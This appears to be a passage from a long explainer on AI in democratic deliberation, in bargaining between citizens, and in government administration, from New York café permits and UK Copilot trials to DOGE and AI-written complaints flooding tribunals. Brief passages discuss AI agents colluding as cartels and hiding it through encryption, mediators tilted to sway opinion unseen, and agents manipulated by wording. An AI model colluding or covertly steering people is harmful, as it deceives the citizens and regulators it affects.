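The vote-counting method favours compromise. Suppose there are three drafts. A would lower the voting age, B would lower it for local elections only, and C would keep it at 18. Two people rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but three of the five prefer B to A and three prefer B to C, so B wins by beating each rival one to one. Tessler and colleagues found that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements people liked.

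"AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" reports experiments with 5,734 participants, in which an AI mediator wrote statements meant to express a group's shared view. In 75 groups, one member also acted as a human mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The AI wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the AI would beat an experienced negotiator.

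Groups also ended up less divided. The gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue grew by about eight points on average after mediation, but did not grow when people only read each other's opinions. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves this gap by 40 points, so the average effect is like one person switching in every fifth discussion. That is modest but useful for 15 minutes' work.

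Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average. Their opinions had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent after the round of criticism. Even so, opinion moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The system does not check facts, so a group that shares a false belief may get a well-written statement of it. Some critics also object to its goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted to steer discussion towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. This answers part of the objection, but a group that votes for the most acceptable wording may still avoid an argument it needs to have.

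Nobody knows whether the method will work for thousands of people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that large groups might get short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten and finally combining the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. But if 300 of the 1,000 hold a minority view, with three at each table, and every table's statement leaves that view out, it will be lost before the second round.

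### Changing people's minds

A system that helps people find common ground can also change their opinions. In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the British population used the Habermas Machine in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the prison population from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

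Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine had swayed people with slanted statements and found no evidence that it had. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI. But they tested a mediator designed to be fair. If an hour's discussion can move opinion by 12 points, whoever trains the mediator would be strongly tempted to tilt it, and participants who never see the rejected drafts would struggle to notice.

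Ordinary chatbots influence voters without any group procedure. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports an experiment with Britain's AI Security Institute in which conversations with AI increased political knowledge as much as people's own internet searches did. This is good if the answers are sound, but in Japan, AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters. Hall says in *Building Political Superintelligence* that this was probably because the models could read plenty of material on that party's website and very little from newspapers or other parties. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project and local groups tested chatbots on practical questions from citizens. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local details.

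Neither failure requires anyone to spread propaganda. A party could gain votes by publishing more text that a model can read, and its rivals would have every reason to do the same. Voters may also leave the conversation more confident without better understanding their own limits, as wisdom requires. In the project's surveys across more than 70 countries, 47 per cent of people said that talking to chatbots made them feel more certain of their beliefs.

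### A bargain between neighbours

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wants AI to help people make deals as well as write statements. His personal essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining took little time and money. It usually doesn't, so governments impose blunt rules.

Suppose Dana plays the drums on Sunday evenings, and Omar, next door, has a newborn baby. An evening's practice is worth £20 to Dana, and quiet is worth £30 to Omar. If Dana has the right to play, Omar could pay her £25 to stop, and both would be £5 better off. But if each would pay £8 to avoid the awkward conversation, that £16 total outweighs their combined gain of £10, so the drumming continues. Krier imagines that each has an AI agent that knows their preferences. The agents agree on £25 in a moment,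 hold the money until the evening passes quietly, and record whether each side keeps its word. Bargaining now costs pennies, so the deal goes ahead.

If Omar has a right to quiet instead, Dana would have to offer him more than £30 to play, and playing is worth only £20 to her. The evening is quiet under either rule, but Omar is £25 poorer if Dana has the right to play. If he can spare only £15, she plays when she has the right and stays silent when he does. So the law affects whether Omar has to pay for quiet, and sometimes whether he gets it. Krier concedes this, and calls the initial choice of rights a constitutional question. He would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics.

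Private deals also depend on shared rules. Courts must enforce the contract if Omar's payment never arrives. Krier wants to settle commercial matters, such as which streets a delivery truck uses, by willingness to pay, and a neighbourhood's values by equal votes. Somebody has to decide which matters are which, and people who would lose a vote but could win an auction will disagree with people in the opposite position. No price will stop someone who wants to release a pathogen, and Krier says that preventing this remains the state's first job. His proposal is thus much less radical than it may seem, because it would replace some local regulation but keep the rules that protect against the gravest dangers.

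A reader of the essay commented that some friction is useful. Before AI, a tailored job application showed some interest in the job, but now anybody can send hundreds. Similarly, when Omar walks to Dana's door, she can tell that the noise really bothers him, while a message from his agent might be one of forty that week.

Easier bargaining also makes it easier to conspire. Krier suggests that when a developer wants to build, residents pool their agents and name a single price, so that no one homeowner can hold out for an excessive payment. He also imagines 10,000 residents doing this in an instant against a polluting factory. Landlords could use the same software to set a single rent. Cartels often collapse because members secretly undercut each other, but agents that monitor one another's prices would catch cheating at once. Krier would forbid agents to break the law, so price-fixing would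 remain illegal. But he also proposes encryption that hides people's preferences, which could make it harder for a regulator to tell a residents' group from a cartel.

His scheme also needs agents that stay loyal. Hall built an AI system to advise on shareholder votes. Its recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily flipped them. A developer who learned which wording swayed the agents could save a good deal of money.

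### From agreed words to binding decisions

Nobody in the Habermas Machine experiments had to pay a tax or give up a right because of the statement they endorsed. People agree more easily when agreeing has no consequences for them, so the results show that AI can help small groups find wording they agree on, but not whether the same people would accept a law based on that wording or obey it after losing the next vote.

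More recent projects connect discussion with decisions, though mostly as advice. In a district of Seoul, 50 residents chosen by lot discussed climate policy while AI sorted comments from other citizens and showed which views many people held, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*. The Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what counts as political bias in an AI system, and over 70 per cent agreed across the groups. That is impressive on such a touchy subject, but AI companies can ignore the result.

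Even with an AI mediator, participants have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that tries to save them time by giving each person an AI representative, which learns their views and argues on their behalf. Users can read what it said and correct it, but someone too busy to join the debate may also be too busy to check the transcript.

Hall's experiment with an AI legislature suggests another problem. Hall gave AI agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing of substance done. People negotiating a constitution eventually get tired or hungry and have reasons to finish, but an AI agent can add another clause with almost no effort. Hall thinks better design can solve this. A length limit or a deadline would be an obvious thing to try, but it would force the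 agents to drop some of their demands, which is also the hard part of politics for people.

Japan's Team Mirai, a party founded in 2025 by the AI engineer Takahiro Anno, comes closest to binding action. A citizen describes a problem to a chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. The citizen must confirm the draft before the party receives it, and if enough others support the idea, the party's lawmakers may submit it to parliament. Before the February 2026 election, the party collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*). It then proposed to keep the sales tax while the major parties promised cuts, and won nearly four million votes and 11 seats in the lower house.

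Winning seats gives the party a say in law, but the software has not removed the conflicts. Many of the party's bills are small and uncontroversial, such as one to extend vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, to men. On divisive issues, the party takes no position and holds a direct vote, acting only if there is consensus. The Cooperative AI Foundation heard about this at a workshop in Seoul, where 57 participants voted on a set of statements. Many of them build or study AI cooperation tools, and the statement they agreed with most widely was that most current tools of this kind will fail under real political incentives.

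Team Mirai's own position illustrates those incentives. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party holds more than two-thirds of the lower house, and in Adnkronos' *Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested*, Anno said the ruling party therefore has little reason to make concessions there. In the upper house, where Team Mirai has one seat, the governing coalition lacks a majority and needs votes from other parties. Jiji Press' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reports that Team Mirai agreed to vote for the coalition's bill to create a secondary capital, which other opposition parties opposed, after the coalition accepted a provision on digital technology.

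## What happens when governments use AI

Much of officials' work in carrying out laws is reading, writing and checking, and several governments have tried using AI for it. The most detailed evaluations come from Britain and cover a modest tool, an assistant inside ordinary office software.

### Minutes saved at the desk

The largest British trial gave 20,000 government employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language model built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. Across all 20,000 employees, that would equal the work of about 1,170 extra full-time staff, assuming a 7.4-hour day. But the users estimated the savings themselves, and the trial had no formal comparison group.

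The Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), tried harder to find out what happened to the time Copilot saved. It gave out 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent of them to volunteers and the rest to staff chosen at random. For one week in November 2024 it asked licence holders to record in a diary each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. About a third returned the diary. If people did not use what Copilot had produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time spent as lost. So a summary that took 5 minutes instead of 20 counted as 15 minutes saved if somebody used it and 5 minutes lost if nobody did.

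After this correction the department still found small time savings on most tasks, with the largest in written work. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot. Slides took over seven minutes less on average but needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. This is weak evidence that productivity did not improve, because the evaluators interviewed only six of these colleagues and did not count the department's finished work. Users were mostly satisfied, especially neurodiverse staff.

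The newest British evaluation, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), has a comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 head-office staff who had Copilot and 2,535 who did not, then adjusted for their jobs, grades and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. However, most users had volunteered or been put forward by colleagues, and nobody had surveyed them before the trial, so the estimated gains could reflect staff who were already quick at email. Users said they spent the saved time on more valuable work such as planning and projects, but nobody checked whether the projects finished sooner.

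These evaluations overlap, because both departments also took part in the cross-government trial. They are also old by AI standards. The pensions department's trial ended in March 2025, and its evaluation appeared ten months later, after the department had given all its staff a free version of the tool. Current models would probably save more time on each task. But the trials measure the effect of adding a tool to an office while leaving its work the same, and better models may not change that result much.

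AI can cut bureaucratic work more directly when the task is narrow. Researchers at Stanford used it to search San Francisco's city code for outdated reporting duties, which require departments to keep writing reports that may no longer serve any purpose. This suits a language model well because the code is too long to read casually, but a lawyer can check each passage the model finds in a minute or two. Duties that the model misses are harder to catch, though missing one only leaves things as they were. Repealing a duty takes a vote, but each repeal removes a piece of work permanently, so the benefit doesn't depend on how officials use the time they save.

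### Tables on the pavement

Sidewalk café permits, which Ilves and Schneider discussed on ChinaTalk, are a harder case because they combine clerical work with judgement and politics. During the pandemic, New York let restaurants set up outdoor tables with few formalities. The city launched a permanent scheme in March 2024, and its Department of Transportation estimated that an application would take eight months.

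By 15 June 2026, restaurants had filed 4,911 applications for outdoor dining and received 1,405 licences, according to Laguerre (2026) in *NYC Review*. The City Comptroller, who audits the city's finances, found that more than half of the licensed restaurants had waited over 19 months, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Tuesday's Headlines* (2026). Fewer than 20 applications got through in eight months, according to *戶外用餐審批等逾19個月 市主計長籲改善* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. The city let many restaurants operate on conditional approval while they waited for a licence.

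The steps fall into three kinds. Clerical steps have a right answer that somebody can look up or copy. Discretionary steps need an official's judgement. Consent steps give other people a chance to object.

| Step | Kind | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant fills in forms and draws its layout | Clerical | Often months of corrections |
| Department checks plans, photographs and documents | Clerical, then discretion | Department could not show |
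| Community board reviews a sidewalk café | Consent | 40 days |
| City Council member reviews it | Consent | 45 days |
| Department advertises a public hearing | Consent | 15 days' notice in the city's official journal |
| Department decides, with the mayor's approval | Discretion | Department could not show |
| Comptroller registers the licence | Clerical | 7.9 days on average |

The outline of the process comes from citymeetings.nyc's *DOT's approval process for outdoor dining applications* (2025) and CBS News' *What's on the ballot in NYC for the 2026 midterm elections?*. The 40-day and 45-day figures come from Streetsblog NYC's *Almost 1,000 Outdoor Dining Permits Stuck in Bureaucratic Backlog* (2026).

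Schneider was probably right that most of the steps are form-filling. In May 2026, 919 restaurants still had no permission to operate, and the department said 670 of them were on hold because they had not supplied legally required information. World Journal describes applicants who corresponded with the department for months about technical documents that few small businesses could produce. An AI system that checked an application on the day the owner filed it and pointed out a missing photograph or a wrong measurement would have helped these people. The Comptroller recommended a similar tool that fills in a restaurant's location data and helps the owner draw the tables. It would need no change in the law.

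In the discretionary steps, a model could flag photographs where a row of tables leaves little room for a wheelchair, and an official could then decide whether the gap is wide enough. AI could help least in the consent steps. It could summarise the neighbours' comments, but the neighbours would still need time to hear about the café and make up their minds, which is what the 40 days are for.

Testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Reasons for low number of fully approved outdoor dining applications* (2025) put the legal timetable at only three to four months and blamed the department for starting the process late, so much of the delay came from neither paperwork nor consent. The department had been sending the Comptroller about 29 permits a month, but from February 2026, after a new mayor took office, it averaged 228, and in July it sent 475. With 2,115 applications pending in June, clearing them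 would have taken six years at the old rate and about nine months at the average new rate. The rise began before May, when the New York City Comptroller (2026) wrote to demand faster reviews. None of these accounts attributes the increase to AI.

### How much faster the whole process gets

Suppose AI can shorten a share f of the time a process takes, and makes that share k times faster. The rest of the process, 1 − f, takes as long as before, and the shortened share now takes f / k. The whole process therefore runs

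1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If f is 0.6 and k is 10, the process takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its old time, so it runs about 2.2 times faster, not 10. Even if AI did its share instantly, the process would run only 2.5 times faster.

The café permits come close to these figures. The department estimates eight months, or about 240 days. If the 40 days, the 45 days and the 15 days of notice follow one another, consent takes 100 days and everything else takes 140, so f is about 0.6. The next table is based on the generous assumption that AI could speed up all 140 days, including the official's judgement. It also includes a hypothetical reform that cuts the consent steps to 20 days.

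| Change | Consent steps | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 140 days | 240 days |
| AI makes everything else ten times faster | 100 days | 14 days | 114 days |
| Reform shortens consent | 20 days | 140 days | 160 days |
| Both | 20 days | 14 days | 34 days |

AI alone roughly halves the time, and the reform alone saves a third. Together they make the process seven times faster, because each removes the bottleneck that remains once the other is in place.

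In November 2026, 64 per cent of New York voters approved a change to the city's charter, according to preliminary results in Streetsblog NYC's *New York City Voters Give Mamdani A Green Light* (2026). The department will decide whether to hold a hearing, newspaper notices will end, notice in the city's journal will fall from 15 days to six, and the Council will lose its power to refuse a sidewalk café. Community boards can still comment. CBS News reports that this could cut the time to get a permit from eight months to two, a fourfold speedup that is more than instant AI could achieve in the example above. The city's estimate also depends on clearing the backlog, though, and the change takes effect only on 1 March 2027, according to World Journal's *五項公投全過關 戶外餐飲、建築審批將簡化* (2026). Common Cause New York, a civic group, opposed the change because it gives residents and the Council less say.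 Using AI for the clerical steps would have preserved their say but sped up permits less.

AI has more to offer when an office is performing badly. If a permit takes 19 months (about 580 days) and consent still takes only 100 days, then f is 0.83, and making the rest ten times faster makes the whole process about four times faster. But better management can also remove that extra delay, as the department showed in 2026. Nobody can calculate f exactly from New York's records because the department could not show how long applications spent at each stage.

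Monge cites an estimate by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, that generative AI could support about 41 per cent of the time public employees spend at work. By the same formula, they would work about 1.7 times faster if AI did all of that work instantly. In a 7.4-hour day, 41 per cent is 182 minutes, and the British civil servants with Copilot thought they had saved 26 minutes, or a seventh of that. Better models may close some of the gap, but part of it is time people spend checking what the model wrote, which the pensions department's staff considered essential.

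### Why adoption takes so long

Better models shorten tasks, but the delay in adopting them depends mostly on the organisation using them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on recent research on digital government and argues that agencies benefit from AI only when they also change their routines, structures and culture. The article offers no new data, but the café permits and the British trials illustrate most of the obstacles it describes.

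Some of the lag comes from rules. Monge notes that a model may already be able to process benefit claims, but the law still requires a public official to answer for each decision. Removing that rule would save time but leave claimants with nobody to hold responsible for a mistake. A government can keep the rule and still use the model to prepare the file, as long as the official has time to read it. An official who must sign 200 decisions a day has about two minutes for each, and the signature soon becomes a formality.

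Poor data is another obstacle. New York's transport department had no complete record of why it refused applications, so a model built to warn restaurants about likely refusals would have had little data to train on, and officials couldn't have checked whether its warnings were right. Xavier reports that researchers studying data sharing between public bodies now focus less on common standards and more on innovation, although any joint system needs the standards first.

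Governments also buy slowly, partly on purpose. Until New York's voters changed the rule in November, only the mayor could approve a city contract worth more than 5 million dollars, including one for an AI system, if the city had awarded it without competitive bidding. Such rules guard against corruption, and Citizens Union, another civic group, supported some of the changes but warned the city to keep its safeguards. Even a popular project takes years. In the same election, voters told the city to replace its scattered applications for building permits with a single system by 2030.

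A lack of skills should be the quickest of these obstacles to remove. Most users in the pensions department taught themselves Copilot by trial and error or learned it from colleagues. In the trade department, self-teaching did more for satisfaction than official training. Staff there were also less likely to use Copilot if their managers seemed hesitant about it, so departments may need to persuade managers before they train staff.

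Incentives are harder to change than skills. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field evaluation of a system for detecting fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms the model flagged did not exist, but the department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the flags because it had no clear process for following them up and nobody was responsible for doing so. Similarly, no ministry would accept responsibility for Victorian boilers.

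Training takes weeks and setting up a follow-up process takes perhaps a few months, but changing the law can take years. A government in a hurry would do best to start with tasks where the law already allows what the tool does and an official is already required to act on the answer.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

The second Trump administration tried to go much faster. Its Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) replaced the US Digital Service, which the Obama administration had created to give federal agencies technical help. Elon Musk led DOGE without a formal title until a few months before September 2025. People disagree about DOGE partly because they disagree about whom officials should obey.

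DOGE's supporters wanted to save money, automate office work and remove rules that they thought held back the economy. Farrell argues in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* that these aims rested on a view of government that *AI as Social Technology* rejects, in which officials exist to carry out orders from the top. There is a respectable democratic argument for that view, because voters can dismiss a president but not a career official who quietly delays the president's policy. If AI can do the clerical work, an elected government depends on fewer people who might obstruct it.

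Critics reply that obstruction is sometimes a safeguard. In Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that DOGE was more about consolidating power than benefiting the public. They accuse it of ignoring privacy and transparency requirements, and note that the administration fired independent inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies. Farrell adds that a machine that helps an American president bypass mid-level officials would help the Chinese Communist Party just as much.

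Schneier and Sanders found that by September 2025 DOGE had saved little money and produced few working examples of automation. Both oppose DOGE, and they were writing after less than a year, so savings might have appeared later. But DOGE had promised speed, and the shortage of working tools counts against that promise. They also list work that AI could have done, such as a first review of documents in disability benefit claims, or routine tasks for immigration judges, who face millions of waiting cases. The administration instead fired some of those judges.

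DOGE's most ambitious plan resembled the search of San Francisco's code. Its "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" was supposed to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Suppose the tool marked 100,000 rules for removal and was wrong about 2 per cent of them. Without a check, the government would abolish 2,000 rules that it should have kept. Lawyers could catch many of these errors by spending an hour on each of the 100,000 rules. At 1,700 working hours a year, this would take about 60 lawyers one year. A national government could easily afford that, so the cost of labour would be a poor reason to skip the check.

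Checking works only if people agree on what counts as an error. They can fairly easily tell whether a report still has readers, but whether a limit on pollution is worth its cost depends on values, and the tool's owners would settle that question when they wrote its instructions. Schneier and Sanders note that Ireland used people to revise its old laws in a non-partisan way, and they think AI is well suited to the same work. They expect the American efforts to be partisan because the politicians behind them openly want deregulation.

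Farrell contrasts DOGE with another group of reformers, on the left and the centre-right, who also complain about red tape. They want to trust officials more, free them from detailed instructions and let them respond to the public. Both groups could buy the same language model, but DOGE would have it report to the minister which officials are slow, while the other reformers would use it to let a clerk approve a simple café without asking three other offices.

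### A state too strong or too weak

The dispute over DOGE is a small version of a danger that Bullock and colleagues expect from artificial general intelligence. They borrow an idea from Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state is strong enough to keep order and protect rights, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power and new technology can shift the balance at any time.

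On one side of the corridor is the "despotic Leviathan", a state that society can no longer restrain. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, so they have long kept registers of births, deaths and incomes. Victorian factory inspectors, for example, needed a register of births. An AI that could read cameras, payments and messages in real time would go much further, letting a government follow every citizen, including those who organise protests against it. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work helped democracy develop because it brought workers together and made their protests harder to suppress. If that is right, a government that could replace its clerks and much of the workforce with AI would have less to fear from a strike.

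The opposite danger is the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to protect rights or provide services. This danger comes from private actors who adopt AI faster than the government. Bullock and colleagues imagine organisations that coordinate thousands of AI agents and outcompete slower, hierarchical institutions. Suppose a company offers to settle disputes between landlords and tenants in an hour, while the housing court takes a year. Most people would choose the company, and over time few would care how the court ruled. Yet the company would write its own rules, tenants could not vote its managers out, and it might favour landlords because they bring it more business.

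These arguments rely on history and theory about a technology that did not yet exist when Bullock and colleagues wrote, so they don't show how likely either outcome is. Governments adopt AI more slowly than companies, which can buy a new model in an afternoon, so a weak state looks like the more immediate risk for most democracies. An overly strong state is the greater worry where rulers already control the courts and the press, because they can order their agencies to adopt a tool and nobody can sue to stop them. The same country might have both problems, for example if its police monitor everyone while its housing court goes unused.

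A remedy for one danger can worsen the other. A government that wants to keep its citizens from drifting to private substitutes has to become faster and better informed, which also gives it more power over them. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, effective human oversight, and rules that governments revise as AI changes. Some of these protections take time, as do public hearings, inspector general investigations and appeals. In the speed-up formula, they all belong to the share that AI cannot shorten. A government that measures only speed will be tempted to abolish them.

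## How AI adds work and risk for institutions

The speed-up formula for café permits measures how fast an office handles each case and assumes that the number of cases stays the same. That number will probably rise, because applicants have language models too. AI also finds weaknesses in software and in the mathematics that protects the internet, which someone then has to repair. This added work can cancel out the time AI saves.

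### A complaint for 12p

Many public services can cope only because complaining is tedious. In the simplest economic model, people file a claim when

q × B > c

where q is their chance of winning, B is what they would win and c is what the claim costs them in money, time and worry. Suppose a refund of council tax, Britain's local property tax, would be worth £300, and writing the appeal takes an evening that the householder values at £50. Only people with a better than one in six chance will bother. A writer in Computer Weekly reckoned that an AI agent would write and submit such an appeal for about 12p. At that price a chance of one in 2,500 is enough.

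The effort of writing a claim used to deter people with hopeless cases, but it also deterred people with good ones. A householder with an even chance of winning would not claim if he found official letters so daunting that he would pay £200 to avoid writing one. The effort favoured people with confidence and free time as much as people with strong cases.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched 12 countries for signs of agentic flooding, including requests that had become longer or more complicated as well as those that had become more numerous. They counted ordinary chatbots as agents. They found 2,288 candidate services and kept the 84 where officials or another reputable source had blamed AI for a change in demand. In 87 per cent of these cases, a person used a language model to write legal-sounding text with little effort,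 then submitted it by hand. Requests had grown longer or more complicated in nine out of ten cases and more numerous in six out of ten. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how much of any surge AI caused, and demand for some of the services began rising before ChatGPT existed. But they included only surges that someone had publicly linked to AI, so they probably missed some AI-related surges. They call the strain so far moderate.

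### Britain's tribunals

The Economist gave a much more alarming account in August 2026. Its leading article, excerpted in The Living Library's *How AI is breaking the British state*, warned that a flood of AI-written complaints would overwhelm bureaucracies built for the post and the telephone. Britain had given citizens broad rights to appeal and object, assuming that few would have the time, temperament or money to use them fully. The article's main evidence was that the backlog in employment tribunals, which settle disputes between workers and employers, had grown by 55 per cent in a year, "in large part due to AI-fuelled claims".

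The 55 per cent figure is accurate. Employment tribunals received 50,000 individual claims in the year to March 2026 and closed 26,000, leaving 64,000 open, according to Workplace Journal's *Employment tribunal caseload hits record high in 2025/26* (2026). The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) records 70,000 open claims at the end of June.

AI's contribution is harder to determine. From April to June the tribunals received 14,000 individual claims, 28 per cent more than a year earlier, and closed 6,100, which was 6 per cent fewer. Those percentages imply that about 10,900 claims arrived and 6,500 closed in the same months of 2025. The backlog was therefore already growing by about 4,400 a quarter before the latest rise, and it now grows by about 7,900. Even if AI caused every extra claim, more than half of the present growth would have happened without those claims.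 Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer, says in Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* that the system has lacked resources for many years and that its delays began before generative AI was in wide use.

The evidence is stronger for applications for interim relief, an emergency order that can keep a dismissed worker on full pay until the tribunal hears the case. In *Applications for interim relief*, Walker and Clarke (2026), the presidents of the tribunals in Scotland and in England and Wales, write that all of Great Britain used to produce perhaps 20 applications a year, and that most offices now receive about 20 a month, often with signs of AI use. Nine offices at that rate would be enough to produce the 100-fold increase that The Economist reported.

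Most of these applications fail, because the worker must already show that they are almost certain to win. But the law requires tribunals to hear them quickly, so judges postpone other people's hearings to make room. Walker and Clarke allow three hours for each: one to read the papers, one for the two sides to speak and one to decide. An office with 20 applications a month spends 60 hours of a judge's time on them, about a week and a half of full-time work. The judges do not object to AI in principle, but say it often produces submissions that are too long, contain irrelevant material and miss the main points.

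### People who win

A rise in claims is good news if the claims are justified. The best evidence that they often are comes from English tribunals that hear parents' appeals over support for children with special educational needs. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* finds that appeals rose from 7.7 for every 100 requests for support in 2016–17 to 18.1 in the latest year, while the share that succeeded stayed close to 100 per cent. That share should have fallen if the additional parents had weak cases, so many families who gave up in earlier years would presumably have won.

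The institute traces most of the growth in these appeals to parents making more requests. The growth began years before ChatGPT, so AI doesn't explain it. But it does show that the effort required had been deterring people with good claims, and AI would reduce that effort.

Tribunals received 46,000 welfare appeals between April and June 2026, up from 30,000 a year earlier. Claimants won 60 per cent of the cases that reached a hearing, the same share as before, but an appeal takes 37 weeks on average, so most of those hearings concerned appeals from before the surge. The share won in early 2027 will be a much better guide to how the additional appeals fare. If it holds, and about two thirds of appeals still go to a hearing, roughly 6,000 more people would get money they were owed from the 16,000 additional appeals. In the German social courts, claimants now challenge refusals more often,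 and Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chance of success has risen.

### A queue that grows while the office speeds up

Suppose an office receives and closes 10,000 cases a month and has 10,000 waiting. AI raises the number it closes by 30 per cent and the number people file by 60 per cent. The office now receives 16,000 cases a month and closes 13,000, so the backlog grows by 3,000 a month. After a year, 46,000 cases are waiting, and a new applicant waits three and a half months instead of one. The staff are closing more cases than before, so a trial that measured only their productivity would look like a success.

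Whether claimants are better off depends on which cases are well founded. Suppose 6,000 of the original 10,000 cases were well founded, and 2,000 of the additional 6,000.

| Situation | Filed each month | Closed each month | Backlog | Good claims decided each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 10,000 | Steady | 6,000 |
| AI on both sides | 16,000 | 13,000 | Grows by 3,000 | 6,500 |
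| AI, and a fee that deters 3,000 new claims | 13,000 | 13,000 | Steady | 6,000 to 8,000 |
| AI, and a redesign that keeps pace | 16,000 | 16,000 | Steady | 8,000 |

Even with a growing queue, the office eventually decides 500 more good claims a month than it used to, but everyone waits, including the 6,000 people who would have filed anyway. A fee stops the queue growing. On these figures, it also gets more good claims decided than the growing queue does, if fewer than half of the people it deters have good claims. The office would not need the fee if it could tell in advance which claims were good.

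In practice, a fee screens people by wealth. Schmitz and colleagues note that such barriers most deter poorer and less digitally literate people, and that many places forbid fees for welfare claims. Officials like these barriers because they are quick to introduce.

### Papers, comments and used cars

Limiting how many papers each person can submit is a gentler barrier than charging fees, and arXiv, a free server where scientists post their papers, has tried it. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that moderators used to rely on a practical limit to how fast anyone could write, and would restrict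 people who went far beyond it. AI has removed that limit. From 1 October, arXiv allowed each submitter two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its tools and procedures.

The preprint server received 42,152 papers in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose only about 1 per cent, and it might have risen faster without the cap. But the cap doesn't limit how many people submit, and just over 21,000 people submitting two papers each would be enough to set the same record.

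arXiv's moderators have lost something besides time. A long, technical paper used to be some evidence that its author had done long, technical work. Broughel applies this thought to American rule-making, in which agencies must invite comments from the public and a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant one. A substantive comment used to take expert knowledge and perhaps a lawyer. Its polish therefore told officials two things they could not observe directly, that the sender had something at stake and had something worth saying. Once AI can write an expert-sounding comment for anybody, the polish tells them nothing.

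Broughel expects the informed commenters to leave for the same reason that owners withdraw good cars in the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and worth 10,000 dollars to a buyer, and half are "lemons" worth 4,000. Buyers can't tell which is which, so they offer the average, 7,000. Owners of good cars want at least 9,000, so they withdraw them. Buyers realise that only lemons are left and offer 4,000. The good cars go unsold, although buyers would have paid a fair price for them if they could have identified them.

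Suppose a furnace manufacturer has measured the effects of a proposed pollution limit. Writing up the results would cost the firm 5,000 dollars, and convincing the agency would be worth 50,000. If one careful comment in five convinces officials, a comment is worth 10,000 dollars on average, so the firm writes it. If officials are weary of fakes and only one in twenty convinces them, it is worth 2,500 and the firm doesn't write it. The remaining comments are then worse on average, which gives officials reason to trust comments even less.

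Fake public comments were a problem before generative AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received 22 million comments when it repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broughel cites the case as a warning about volume. It shows that fake comments can flood a comment process, but not that informed commenters stayed away.

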